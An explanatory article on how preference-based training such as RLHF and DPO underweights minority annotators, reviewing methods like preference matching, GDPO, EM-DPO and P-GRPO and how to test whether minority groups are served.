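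The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could meet its quotas for young people and for Muslims without including any young Muslims. Income isn't among the seven attributes, so these quotas wouldn't guarantee the low-income annotators in the grant example their 20%.

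Even guaranteeing a group 20% of the weight may not change which answer users see. Suppose only five of the hundred annotators had come from low-income families. Equal weights would give a split of 95 to 5, and at a beta of 0.1 the policy would favour A by about 6 trillion to one. If the developer reweights the labels to match a population that is 20% low-income, the odds fall to about a million to one, so students still practically never see B. If the same group opposed everyone else on fifty questions, the policy would favour the majority's answer on all of them.

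Reweighting matters when a majority of the population is a minority among the annotators. If 60% of the population preferred B but only 40% of the annotators did, correcting the shares would change the odds from 58 to 1 against B to 58 to 1 in favour of it. Even after reweighting, the preference of a group that is a minority in the population prevails only when enough other people share it.

### A share of the outputs

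To give a minority a share of the model's answers, a developer has to stop the policy from amplifying the majority's lead. Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the best policy match the reward model's predicted preferences. They showed that, apart from some less relevant terms, the replacement has to be minus the logarithm of the policy's own probability:

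$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. In the grant example, A's score exceeds B's by $\log 4$, so the best policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, regardless of what the reference model did. This result is called preference matching.

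With no reference model in the objective, nothing keeps the policy close to ordinary language, and strings of random words vastly outnumber sensible sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences, which would be zero for a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

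Matching the reward model also doesn't always match people's preferences. In the earlier example with three replies, 55% of annotators liked the one about loans best, 25% the one about scholarships and 20% the one about the grant. The fitted scores were 0.63, 0.84 and 0. Preference matching turns these scores into shares of 36%, 45% and 19%, so the policy mentions scholarships most often, although only a quarter of annotators put them first.

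Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, keeps the reference model but separates two effects that the KL penalty combines:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy produces answers that the reference model finds improbable. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the two terms add up to the usual KL penalty. For two replies, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to

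$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of annotators who prefer it. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a neutral reference model, the answers match the labels. A lopsided reference model does much less damage than under standard training. If it produced A 99 times as often as B, then with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1 the policy would still give B in about 14% of answers.

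Slocum and colleagues don't recommend full proportionality in practice, because quality falls as variety rises. They found that a setting between that and standard training worked best. In one of their illustrations, $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this would give A odds of about 1,000 to 1 instead of a million to one, but B would still be left out of nearly every answer.

In their experiments on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest group of grade-school problems, where the model had 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better, probably because it tried a wider range of approaches. A user who gets a single answer to a question with a known solution doesn't benefit from that variety. Variety that comes from labelling errors doesn't help either. If the twenty labels for B were mistakes, a policy that matches the labels would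 repeat the mistake in a fifth of its answers.

### Choosing a stance before writing

Matching probabilities over whole replies is difficult because the same view can appear in thousands of wordings. Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduced, avoids this by making the model choose a stance before it writes. They call the stance a belief, $b$, and split the policy into two parts:

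$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid b,x)$$

One part of the loss makes the probability of each stance match its share of the group. The other is a DPO loss in which the stance is part of the input, so labels from people with opposite views no longer cancel out. In the grant example, the model would choose "cost is the main obstacle" 20% of the time and then write a reply that mentions the grant.

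Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations based on surveys in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They measured the distance between the model's stances and each country's real distribution of opinion, where zero is a perfect match. The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate the preferred responses.

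| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The match was much worse after DPO than after imitation alone. During DPO training, the margins on labels for the least common view were negative and kept falling, while GDPO raised the margins for both common and uncommon views. But imitation alone already achieves most of GDPO's advantage over DPO, so most of that advantage comes from not making the match worse, as DPO does.

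A correct distribution of stances doesn't guarantee a correct distribution of answers. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the Pythia model's answers expressed the stance the model had chosen. The method also needs stance labels. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that many preference datasets lack these labels and that each group needs its own model.

### Proportional shares without group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportional outputs using only the share of people who prefer one reply to the other in each pair. Their ideal is random dictatorship, a rule that picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite reply, so each reply appears in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

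Comparison shares don't contain enough information to do this exactly. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50-50, and nobody likes B best. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison again splits 50-50, but now nobody likes A best. A developer who sees only the percentages can't tell these populations apart.

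The shares do set an upper limit on how many people can have a given reply as their favourite. If 80% of people prefer scholarships to the grant, then at most 20% can like the grant best. For each reply $i$, Kim and colleagues take the lowest share it gets in any comparison, $u_i$, and make its probability proportional to that:

$$u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(i \succ j), \qquad \pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

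With only replies A and B, the $u$ values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the answers match the labels exactly. The example with three replies shows how far the method can miss:

| Reply | People who like it best | $u_i$ | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 55% | 0.55 | 46% |
| Scholarships | 25% | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| Grant | 20% | 0.20 | 17% |

The method guarantees every group at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share, or 83% of it here. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons themselves. The guarantee is much weaker in bad cases. With $M$ options, no method that uses only comparison shares can always guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

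This rule is harder to manipulate than the Borda count or maximin. The people who like the grant best can raise its share by pretending to prefer loans to scholarships, but only from 17% to 20%, their true share of the population. More generally, Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's share above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting, a worst-case limit of 60% for a 20% group.

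A rule that gives each group some of the answers can't always choose the reply that would win a majority vote against each alternative. Kim and colleagues measure this trade-off using rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a random film 77.8% of the time, but at least one group never saw its favourite. For the proportional method, the figure was 59.9%, but the worst-treated group got about 49% of its proportional share.

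The results for language models are less clear. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the preferences of simulated groups. When the groups wanted different writing styles, the worst-treated group received 50% of its proportional share, up from 38% with DPO. When they wanted different levels of expertise in the answers, the figure rose only from 13% to 14%. The study used GPT-4.1 to classify which group each answer suited, and classification errors could hide some of the effect.

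### What a lottery gives each student

Suppose the developer succeeds completely, so that A makes up 80% of the answers and B 20%, and that the users have the same mix of incomes as the annotators. Because the policy doesn't know who is asking, a high-income student gets A 80% of the time and a low-income student gets B 20% of the time. The share of users who get the reply they prefer is

$$0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 68\%$$

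If the model gave everyone A, 80% of users would get the reply they prefer. The table compares this policy with two others and gives the total value of each for a hundred students, assuming A is worth 1 to each high-income student and B is worth 10 to each low-income student.

| Policy | Users who get the reply they prefer | Low-income students who see B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 80% | 0% | 80 |
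| A or B at random, 80-20 | 68% | 20% | 104 |
| Everyone gets B | 20% | 100% | 200 |
| The reply depends on the user | 100% | 100% | 280 |

The lottery produces more total value than giving everyone A, because the few low-income students who see B gain so much. But it can't do better than giving everyone the single reply with the higher total, since the lottery's total is a weighted average of the totals for A and B. If B were worth only 2 to each low-income student, the lottery's total would be 72, less than the 80 from always giving A.

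The lottery leaves four in five low-income students without information about the grant, although the model could have told all of them. Lotteries are a fair way to allocate something scarce, such as a kidney or a place at a popular school, but a sentence about the grant isn't scarce. A student who asked five times would have a 67% chance of seeing B at least once, but someone who has never heard of the grant has no reason to keep asking.

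Proportional outputs are more useful when people look at many answers together. A researcher who uses a model to estimate how a country would respond to a survey needs minority views to appear as often as they do in that country. Yao and colleagues mention this kind of use. Someone who asks for twenty ideas also benefits if they don't all reflect the majority's taste.

### Making the answer depend on the user

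Before chatbots became widespread, researchers were already keeping annotators' views separate until the moment of decision. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would judge an online comment. A developer then specified a jury, for example one with more women for comments that might harass women, and the system combined the predicted votes of annotators who fitted the description. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications. The developer still had to decide who sat on the jury, but that choice was explicit and easy to change.

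A chatbot could consult annotators who resemble the user. The usual way to do something similar is to give the reward model some information $c$ about the person:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x,c) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,c)-r(x,B,c)\big)$$

If $c$ contains family income, the eighty labels for A and the twenty for B no longer conflict, because they apply to different values of $c$. A low beta is then harmless, since it makes the policy give each group its preferred reply almost every time. In the PAFO experiments, most of the minority's gain came from giving the reward model information about who the user was.

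Personalisation needs fairly accurate information, though. Suppose the developer doesn't know anyone's income but has a signal, such as a postcode, that classifies 75% of each income group correctly. Of the hundred annotators, it marks 15 low-income people and 20 high-income people as low-income, so most labels in the marked group still favour A. At a beta of 0.1, the policy gives marked users A at odds of about 18 to 1, so even low-income users who are classified correctly usually get the answer the majority prefers.

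With a signal that is right 90% of the time, the marked group contains 18 low-income and 8 high-income people, and the policy gives them B almost every time. Overall, 90% of users get the reply they prefer. The policy switches to B for the marked group when the signal's accuracy passes 80%. A smaller minority would require a more accurate signal.

The 75% signal would be useful to a developer who considered the stakes. If B is worth 10 to a low-income student and A is worth 1 to anyone else, the model should give B whenever the chance that the user is a low-income student exceeds 1 in 11. That chance is 43% for marked users and 8% for the rest, so marked users should get B and the rest should get A. The labels alone can't justify this choice, because they don't record how much each reply mattered.

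### Inferring intent from the prompt

Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, try to work out what a user wants from the text of the prompt. A language model breaks the prompt into smaller questions, the system adds relevant passages from Wikipedia after checking them, and a small classifier predicts the user's intention, $\mathcal{I}$. The reward for a reply then includes a bonus for matching that intention:

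$$r'(x,y,\mathcal{I}) = r(x,y,\mathcal{I}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,\mathcal{I})$$

The function sim measures how similar the reply is to the intention, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues prove that the bonus widens the preferred reply's margin when that reply matches the intention better. But if the classifier predicts the wrong intention, the bonus can favour the wrong reply.

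The researchers built a benchmark of 7,303 examples covering religion, food, health, regional customs, language and music, and kept 731 for the final test. GPT-4 rated answers from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, above the benchmark's reference answers 68.1% of the time after A-IPO training, compared with 58.6% after DPO and 61.8% after GDPO. The 24.8-point gain highlighted in the paper is over the base model, which won 43.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the inferred intention with a fixed average, the win rate fell to 58.4%, so inferring the intention seems to account for the improvement over DPO.

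A language model wrote these examples and was told to include clues about the user's background. The preferred reply respected the intended preference, and the rejected one ignored or contradicted it. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can use clues that are present, which is easier than finding out what real users want. Wang and colleagues also infer the benefit to minorities from the overall scores and don't report minorities' scores separately.

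In the grant example, the prompt may not reveal the student's income. A high-income student and a low-income student can both type "How should I prepare for college?", and a method that uses only the prompt must treat them alike. The method would help a student who added that nobody in the family had been to college, but the students who most need the grant may not know that such details matter.

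### One reply that covers both needs

The model could also avoid guessing a student's income. Suppose reply C contains nearly all the advice in A, plus one sentence saying that students from low-income families may qualify for a Pell Grant. Each high-income student values it at 0.9, slightly less than A, and each low-income student values it at 9. The total for a hundred students is 252, which is 90% of what the developer could achieve by knowing everyone's income, and no student has to disclose theirs.

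Yet most of the methods above would rarely choose C. Eighty people prefer A to C, so A wins the vote and has the highest Borda count. Kim and colleagues' rule would give C only about 17% of the answers, because proportional rules favor first choices and C is everyone's second choice. They acknowledge that their notion of proportionality ignores lower-ranked preferences and leave this to future work. Maximin would do better if the developer measured the benefits on a common scale. The developer also has to include a reply like C among the options, since comparing A with B can't show that a better combination exists.

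On contested questions, one answer can set out several views. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model whose answers matched these proportions would give one user in ten only the case for tax cuts. A single answer could instead describe all four proposals and how much support each has, so every user would learn that the minority views exist.

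Combined answers have drawbacks too. They are longer, which some users dislike, and an answer that lists every view can make a false claim look respectable. A reply about whether vaccines cause autism shouldn't give a fifth of its space to the claim that they do just because a fifth of annotators believe it. Some choices also can't be combined. A wedding speech has to be either funny or solemn at any given moment, and for a model helping to write one, asking the user which they want is better than trying to do both.

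### Privacy and stereotyping

Sortition requires demographic information only about annotators, whom the developer can pay and ask for consent, while answers that depend on the user require information about everyone who uses the model. People may not want a company to know their income, religion or health, and they have no choice if a system infers these things from old conversations. A short question such as "Would it help to talk about how to pay for college?" requires them to reveal much less. It also works for students who have never heard of the grant, because they only need to know that cost is a problem.

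Inferences drawn from a person's group can also be wrong about that person. Wang and colleagues use the example "Which drink most-likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease?" and criticise DPO for missing the cultural context. They prompt a language model to list religious, cultural and gender clues from the name, and the sample output includes "Muslim". In a later prompt, they warn against asserting religion or behaviour from a name alone and say that medical evidence should come first. But a system that has already marked the patient as Muslim may still be less likely to mention alcohol, which could be a dangerous omission. Wang and colleagues also warn that mistaken inferences may amplify stereotypes.

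The harm depends on what the model does with the guess. Even with the 90% accurate signal, 8 of the 26 people it marks as low-income are not. If the model gives them a sentence about the grant, those 8 lose almost nothing. If it instead steers all 26 towards cheaper colleges and away from ambitious ones, they could lose a great deal, including the 18 it judged correctly.

Accurate information can cause a similar problem. Suppose twelve of the twenty low-income annotators chose A because they gave up on college long ago. A model that conditions on income would learn that low-income people prefer A by 12 to 8, and at a beta of 0.1 it would give them A at odds of about 58 to 1. It would then withhold the grant from people who qualify for it because others with low incomes had given up on college. Personalising by group also leaves a minority within each group, which standard training underweights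 as it did the original minority.

### Different answers to the same contested question

In the grant example, the two groups want different replies because their circumstances differ. A reply that leaves out the grant doesn't mislead a high-income student, who can't get it. But if users ask whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die, and the model gives each user the argument their group prefers, it could satisfy 100% of users without any of them hearing the other side.

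This would undo much of what Mill wanted from dissent, since an unpopular opinion can't correct anyone if only the people who already hold it encounter it. Proportional outputs do slightly better, because a user would sometimes get an argument they disagree with, but each answer still gives only one side. An answer that includes both sides shows every user the disagreement.

Personalisation is much easier to defend when it adapts to a user's needs, such as budget, language, disability or preferred answer length, than when it adapts to what the user already believes about a disputed question. On factual questions, adapting to beliefs can be harmful. If most members of some group think a useless treatment works, a reward model that conditions on membership will learn to favour answers that recommend it to them.

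The boundary between adapting an answer to the user and hiding other views isn't always clear. A religious user who asks how to cope with grief may want an answer that draws on their faith, and giving one doesn't amount to hiding the alternatives. The user can make this clear by asking for a religious perspective. If the model instead infers their faith from their name without saying so, the user doesn't get to choose and may never learn that other people get a different answer.

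### Rules that have to bind everyone

Some decisions can't vary between users. Suppose 80% of annotators think a model should refuse to explain how to make a dangerous poison, and 20% think it should answer. A policy that matched these shares would answer one request in five. Anyone who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of getting the instructions, so in practice the model would have no refusal policy.

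Letting the answer depend on the user also fails. People who want to misuse the information would claim to belong to whichever group gets it. The people they might poison aren't part of the conversation, so the preferences of the person asking can't settle the question. The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases, such as deciding whether a model should help users find a private individual's address.

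When one rule has to bind everyone, a group can have a fair share only in making the rule. Sortition suits this purpose better than it suits the grant example, where the developer could have given different students different replies. A representative panel could also discuss the rule and hear from the people it affects, which annotators can't do when they label preferences separately. But a 20% minority could still lose on every rule.

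A developer could let the minority decide some of the rules that don't prevent serious harm. Suppose the model needs ten common rules on matters such as whether it draws religious figures or gives opinions on living politicians. A group that makes up a fifth of the panel could decide the two that matter most to it. It would have to give up influence over the other eight, so it would have a reason to be honest about its priorities. The refusal to explain poisons shouldn't be part of this bargain, because the danger to other people justifies it regardless of how many annotators support it.

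## Finding minority groups and testing whether they were served

To give a minority's labels more weight, a developer has to know which labels those are. In the grant example, family income identifies them because all twenty low-income annotators prefer reply B and nobody else does, but real groups are seldom that uniform. After training, the developer also has to check whether the model serves the group, which an overall score can hide.

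### Declared groups

Developers can ask annotators who they are or what they value, or infer groups from how they label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a similar range of annotator information, from knowing only that two labels came from the same person to questionnaires that reveal a person's type.

Demographic questions are easy to ask, and developers can compare the answers with a census. But a group's average can be a poor guide to its members. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring an individual's characteristics from the group's the "ecological fallacy."

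Suppose 12 of the 20 low-income annotators and 8 of the 80 high-income annotators prefer B. The preference is six times as common among low-income annotators, yet 40% of those who hold it have high incomes. If the developer multiplies the weight of every low-income annotator by four, the totals are 104 for A and 56 for B. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of A are still about 490 to 1. Multiplying the weights of only the 20 annotators who prefer B by four would make the odds even.

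Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, measured both differences between groups and agreement within them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. (These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a distance on the scale.)

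Within each group, however, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.38 among women and the same among men. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but a developer who knows only that an annotator is a woman still can't reliably predict how she will rate a particular reply.

Survey answers can relate more directly to the judgement in question. Fleisig and colleagues improved their predictions by combining survey answers with demographics, but in the PRISM data people's stated values correlated only weakly with their later ratings. A specific question, such as whether the annotator would need help to pay for college, will probably identify supporters of B better than a general question about values.

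### Groups inferred from labels

Clustering requires only an identifier that links each annotator's labels, so annotators don't have to answer personal questions. MaxMin-RLHF assigns every annotator to exactly one group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) introduced EM-DPO, which instead estimates the probability that an annotator belongs to each of $K$ hidden types.

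The method trains one policy per type and alternates between two steps. First, it computes the probability that annotator $i$ is of type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s $j$-th choice, $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability policy $k$ implies for that choice, and $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of annotators of type $k$. The second step sets $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators and trains each policy $k$ with DPO, weighting every label from annotator $i$ by $\gamma_{ik}$.

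Suppose the method has found one type with 80% of annotators and another with 20%. A reply that mentions the grant has a 20% chance of winning a comparison under the first type's policy and an 80% chance under the second's. Someone who chooses one such reply is equally likely to be of either type. Someone who chooses three has a 94% chance of belonging to the smaller type, so their labels count almost fully towards that type's policy. Cao and colleagues use a similar procedure in RE-PO to estimate each annotator's reliability instead of their type.

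Chidambaram and colleagues prove that asking each person to choose once between two options isn't enough to identify the types of annotator, however many people take part. Suppose half the annotators like long replies and half like short ones, equally strongly. Pairwise comparisons among a long, a medium and a short reply would then all split 50-50, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

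Their remedy is to ask people to choose among three replies. If each person values their preferred extreme at 2, the medium reply at 0 and the other extreme at −2, the choices split 44%, 12% and 44%. Indifferent annotators would choose each reply a third of the time. The general proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that an annotator's type is unrelated to the prompts and replies they see. Many varied two-way choices from the same person also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

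The researchers tested the method on simulated people. In one experiment, 1,500 simulated users from four countries answered 32 opinion questions each. The table shows how often the policies predicted the users' choices.

| Country and share of the data | One DPO policy | EM-DPO | Separate policies, country known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia, 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
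| Mexico, 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan, 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gains the most, but the second smallest loses. The test also used whichever EM-DPO policy best suited each country's users, information that a deployed system wouldn't have.

In a harder experiment, two simulated personalities wanted exactly opposite things and each person made a single choice. A single DPO policy predicted the two groups' choices 53% and 51% of the time. EM-DPO did little better with two-way choices, at 52% and 55%, but three-way choices raised its accuracy to 58% for both groups. That was still far below the 76% and 77% reached by policies trained with the true groups and plentiful data. Accuracy for a third, larger personality fell from 67% to 63%.

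Chidambaram and colleagues then combine the policies into one by minimising the largest regret, which is how far a group's average reward falls below what its own best policy would give it. Unlike maximin, this does not depend on the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards. If B is worth 10 more than A to each low-income annotator and A is worth 1 more than B to everyone else, minimising the larger regret gives B in 91% of answers. The result still depends on the units in which each group's rewards are measured. In the country experiment, their method's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

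Clustering has its own weaknesses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* criticises EM-DPO for lacking guarantees and needing extra assumptions to identify types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the starting point and that real preferences probably vary continuously. Clustering also doesn't show what the members of a group have in common. They might be people who need the grant, people who like bullet points, or people who clicked at random, and the developer has to read the labels or talk to the annotators to find out.

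### Separate reference models for satisfied and dissatisfied users

Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, also infer groups but define the minority differently. They used 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the person seeking help regularly rated the supporter from 1 to 5. They counted users as the minority if at most 60% of the ratings those users gave were 4 or 5, which covered 18.6% of conversations.

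The minority users are dissatisfied, but they don't clearly want the opposite of what others want. Both groups preferred emotional support to suggestions and questions, and the minority did so more strongly. The majority gave emotional support high ratings 94% of the time, compared with 91% for suggestions and questions, while the minority did so 44% and 33% of the time.

The method starts with two copies of a model that predicts ratings. It assigns each user to the copy that better predicts their conversations, trains each copy on its own users, and repeats. This raised the strongest version's F1 score for the minority, weighted by the frequency of each rating class, from 0.37 to 0.70. But that version became worse at recognising the minority's high ratings (0.53 to 0.46) and the majority's low ones (0.21 to 0.08). The copies may largely have learned that one group gives low ratings and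 the other gives high ones.

Fu and colleagues then use the two copies as reference models while training a single policy with reinforcement learning. A single reference model may have learned mostly majority patterns, and the KL penalty would pull the policy back towards them even for minority users. With two, the penalty for each conversation depends on whichever copy predicts that conversation better. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the average F1 over high and low ratings from 0.55 to 0.61 in one version of the model and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.59 in another. The comparison combines all users, so it doesn't show how the second reference model affected the minority.

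### When the groups are wrong

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, tested how much a method depends on correct groups. (This is not the team behind A-IPO.) They started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of that sample. Their version, P-GRPO, compares an answer's reward $R$ with the past rewards of the user's cluster $p$:

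$$\tilde{A} = \frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

The mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ are computed from all rewards the cluster has received so far. The aim is to give enough influence on training to groups whose rewards are usually low or vary little.

The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of films that about 6,000 people watched. The model had to predict which of several films a person watched next. The researchers sorted people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, then replaced a growing share of the cluster labels with random ones.

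| Method and share of random cluster labels | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, 0% | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 points |
| P-GRPO, 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| P-GRPO, 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 points |
| P-GRPO, 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

The 3.8-point improvement shrinks to 0.1 points when all the labels are random, so it came from the information in the clusters. Rough groups can still be useful, since nearly two thirds of the improvement remains when half the labels are random.

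Wang and colleagues write that the gap returns towards the level of ordinary GRPO, but in their figures it ends about 6 points wider than that level. Bad groups might therefore be worse for equality than no groups, though the evidence is weak. The researchers say that fully random clusters should behave like a single cluster, yet a single cluster had a gap of only 10.1 points in a separate test. The gap may vary a lot from run to run.

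### Groups too small to cluster

Using more clusters can separate smaller groups, but it leaves fewer people to learn from in each cluster. On MovieLens, the gap was narrowest with 20 clusters, at 6.9 points, then widened to 16.9 with 30 and 26.9 with 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to clusters having too little data.

Part of the gap between clusters could also be chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 75% on each of 50 clusters, and the researchers asked 40 test questions per cluster, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 30 percentage points. A developer who compares many small groups should therefore expect some to look badly served when they aren't.

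Fu and colleagues found similarly erratic results when they divided their minority further. F1 ranged from 0 to 1 in subgroups of two to five members. They describe the members as users, but the members are probably individual ratings, because all the subgroups together contain several times as many members as the test data has conversations. Either way, the subgroups are too small to show whom the model serves.

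A group that is too small to form its own cluster usually joins a larger one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators use screen readers and dislike tables, and the method places them in a cluster of 200 whose other members like structured answers. They make up only 5% of the cluster, so a policy trained for it at a beta of 0.1 will give them tables almost every time, just as a single policy for everyone would. Giving the cluster extra weight strengthens the preference they oppose. The developer can avoid this by recruiting more screen-reader users or by asking them what they need.

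### People in several groups

Most people belong to several groups, and a model can serve each group equally well while failing people who belong to a particular two of them. Suppose a chatbot satisfies all urban low-income students and all rural high-income students, but only half of rural low-income students and half of urban high-income students. If the four combinations are equally common, the chatbot satisfies 75% of rural, urban, low-income and high-income students alike, so checking one attribute at a time would reveal no difference.

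Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Seven attributes with four categories each produce 16,384 combinations, fifteen times the number of people in Ali and colleagues' study. Developers have to choose the combinations that matter for the question, such as income and immigration status for advice about student aid.

A person may side with one group about money and with another about religion. EM-DPO can't represent this because it assumes that each annotator has only one type. If it gives an annotator a 50% chance of being each of two types, those probabilities reflect uncertainty about which one applies. Clustering each topic separately would let a person belong to different groups on different topics, but it would leave fewer labels per person for each clustering.

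Wang and colleagues warn that users near the boundary of a cluster may be served badly. They recommend letting users see their assigned group, change it and opt out of personalisation.

### Three levels of survival

A minority's preference can survive one stage of training and disappear at the next, so a developer needs to test three things:

1. Reward model: on what share of the group's preference pairs does the group's choice get the higher score?
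2. Policy: how often do members of the group prefer the trained policy's output to the reference model's?
3. Delivery: what share of the group's members get the replies they prefer when they use the deployed system?

In the grant example with equal weights, the minority's preference fails at the first level because the reward model scores A higher and so ranks all twenty of the minority's pairs wrongly.

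With a personalised system, the failure can occur after the reward model is trained. Suppose the reward model is given each annotator's income and ranks the pair correctly for both groups, and the policy gives B in 90% of its answers to anyone the system identifies as low-income. If the system identifies only 60% of low-income students and gives the rest A, 54% of low-income students see B.

Many experiments stop at the first level. Chidambaram and colleagues measured how well policies predict a group's choices, which tests ranking even though EM-DPO has no separate reward model. Fu and colleagues predicted ratings. Other researchers had a language model judge the outputs, which approximates the second level if its judgments match the group's preferences. To test delivery, researchers have to let members of the group use the system without stating their preferences.

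### Averages that hide a loss

At each level, the developer needs a separate result for the group. Suppose 80% of the test pairs come from the majority and 20% from the minority:

| Reward model | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| After | 85% | 30% | 74% |

The average rises by 6 points even though the minority's accuracy halves. With this mixture, each point the majority gains can offset a loss of up to four points for the minority in the average. With a 5% minority, it could offset a loss of up to 19 points.

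Something similar may have happened in Wang and colleagues' comparison with Variational Preference Learning, a method that infers a hidden description of each user. The method raised accuracy on MovieLens from 71.9% to 75.3%, but the gap between the best and worst clusters grew from 12.5 to 23.2 points. We would need each cluster's accuracy before and after to know whether the worst cluster lost accuracy or only gained less than the others.

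### How many people should rate each item

Researchers also need enough raters to know what a group prefers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study in which researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology built a simulator from five datasets of human ratings and compared thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters. The usual one to five raters per item often weren't enough to compare two models reliably, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item.

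About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters. Many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring how often a model matches the majority's label, while fewer items with many more raters for each worked better for comparing the whole spread of opinion.

The number of ratings needed per item varies across studies. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, telling two models apart by their average error took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. More similar models require more ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of many documents ranked systems more consistently than two ratings on each of half as many. It compared systems' overall quality, and a second rating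 of the same document adds little to that comparison.

Raters also carry habits from one item to the next, so a strict rater who judges 100 items contributes the same strictness 100 times. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on the DICES data and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

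A random panel of ten raters will include nobody from a 20% minority about 11% of the time, and nobody from a 5% minority about 60% of the time. A panel needs 45 raters to have a 90% chance of including at least one member of the smaller group, and one person's ratings aren't enough to tell what the group prefers.

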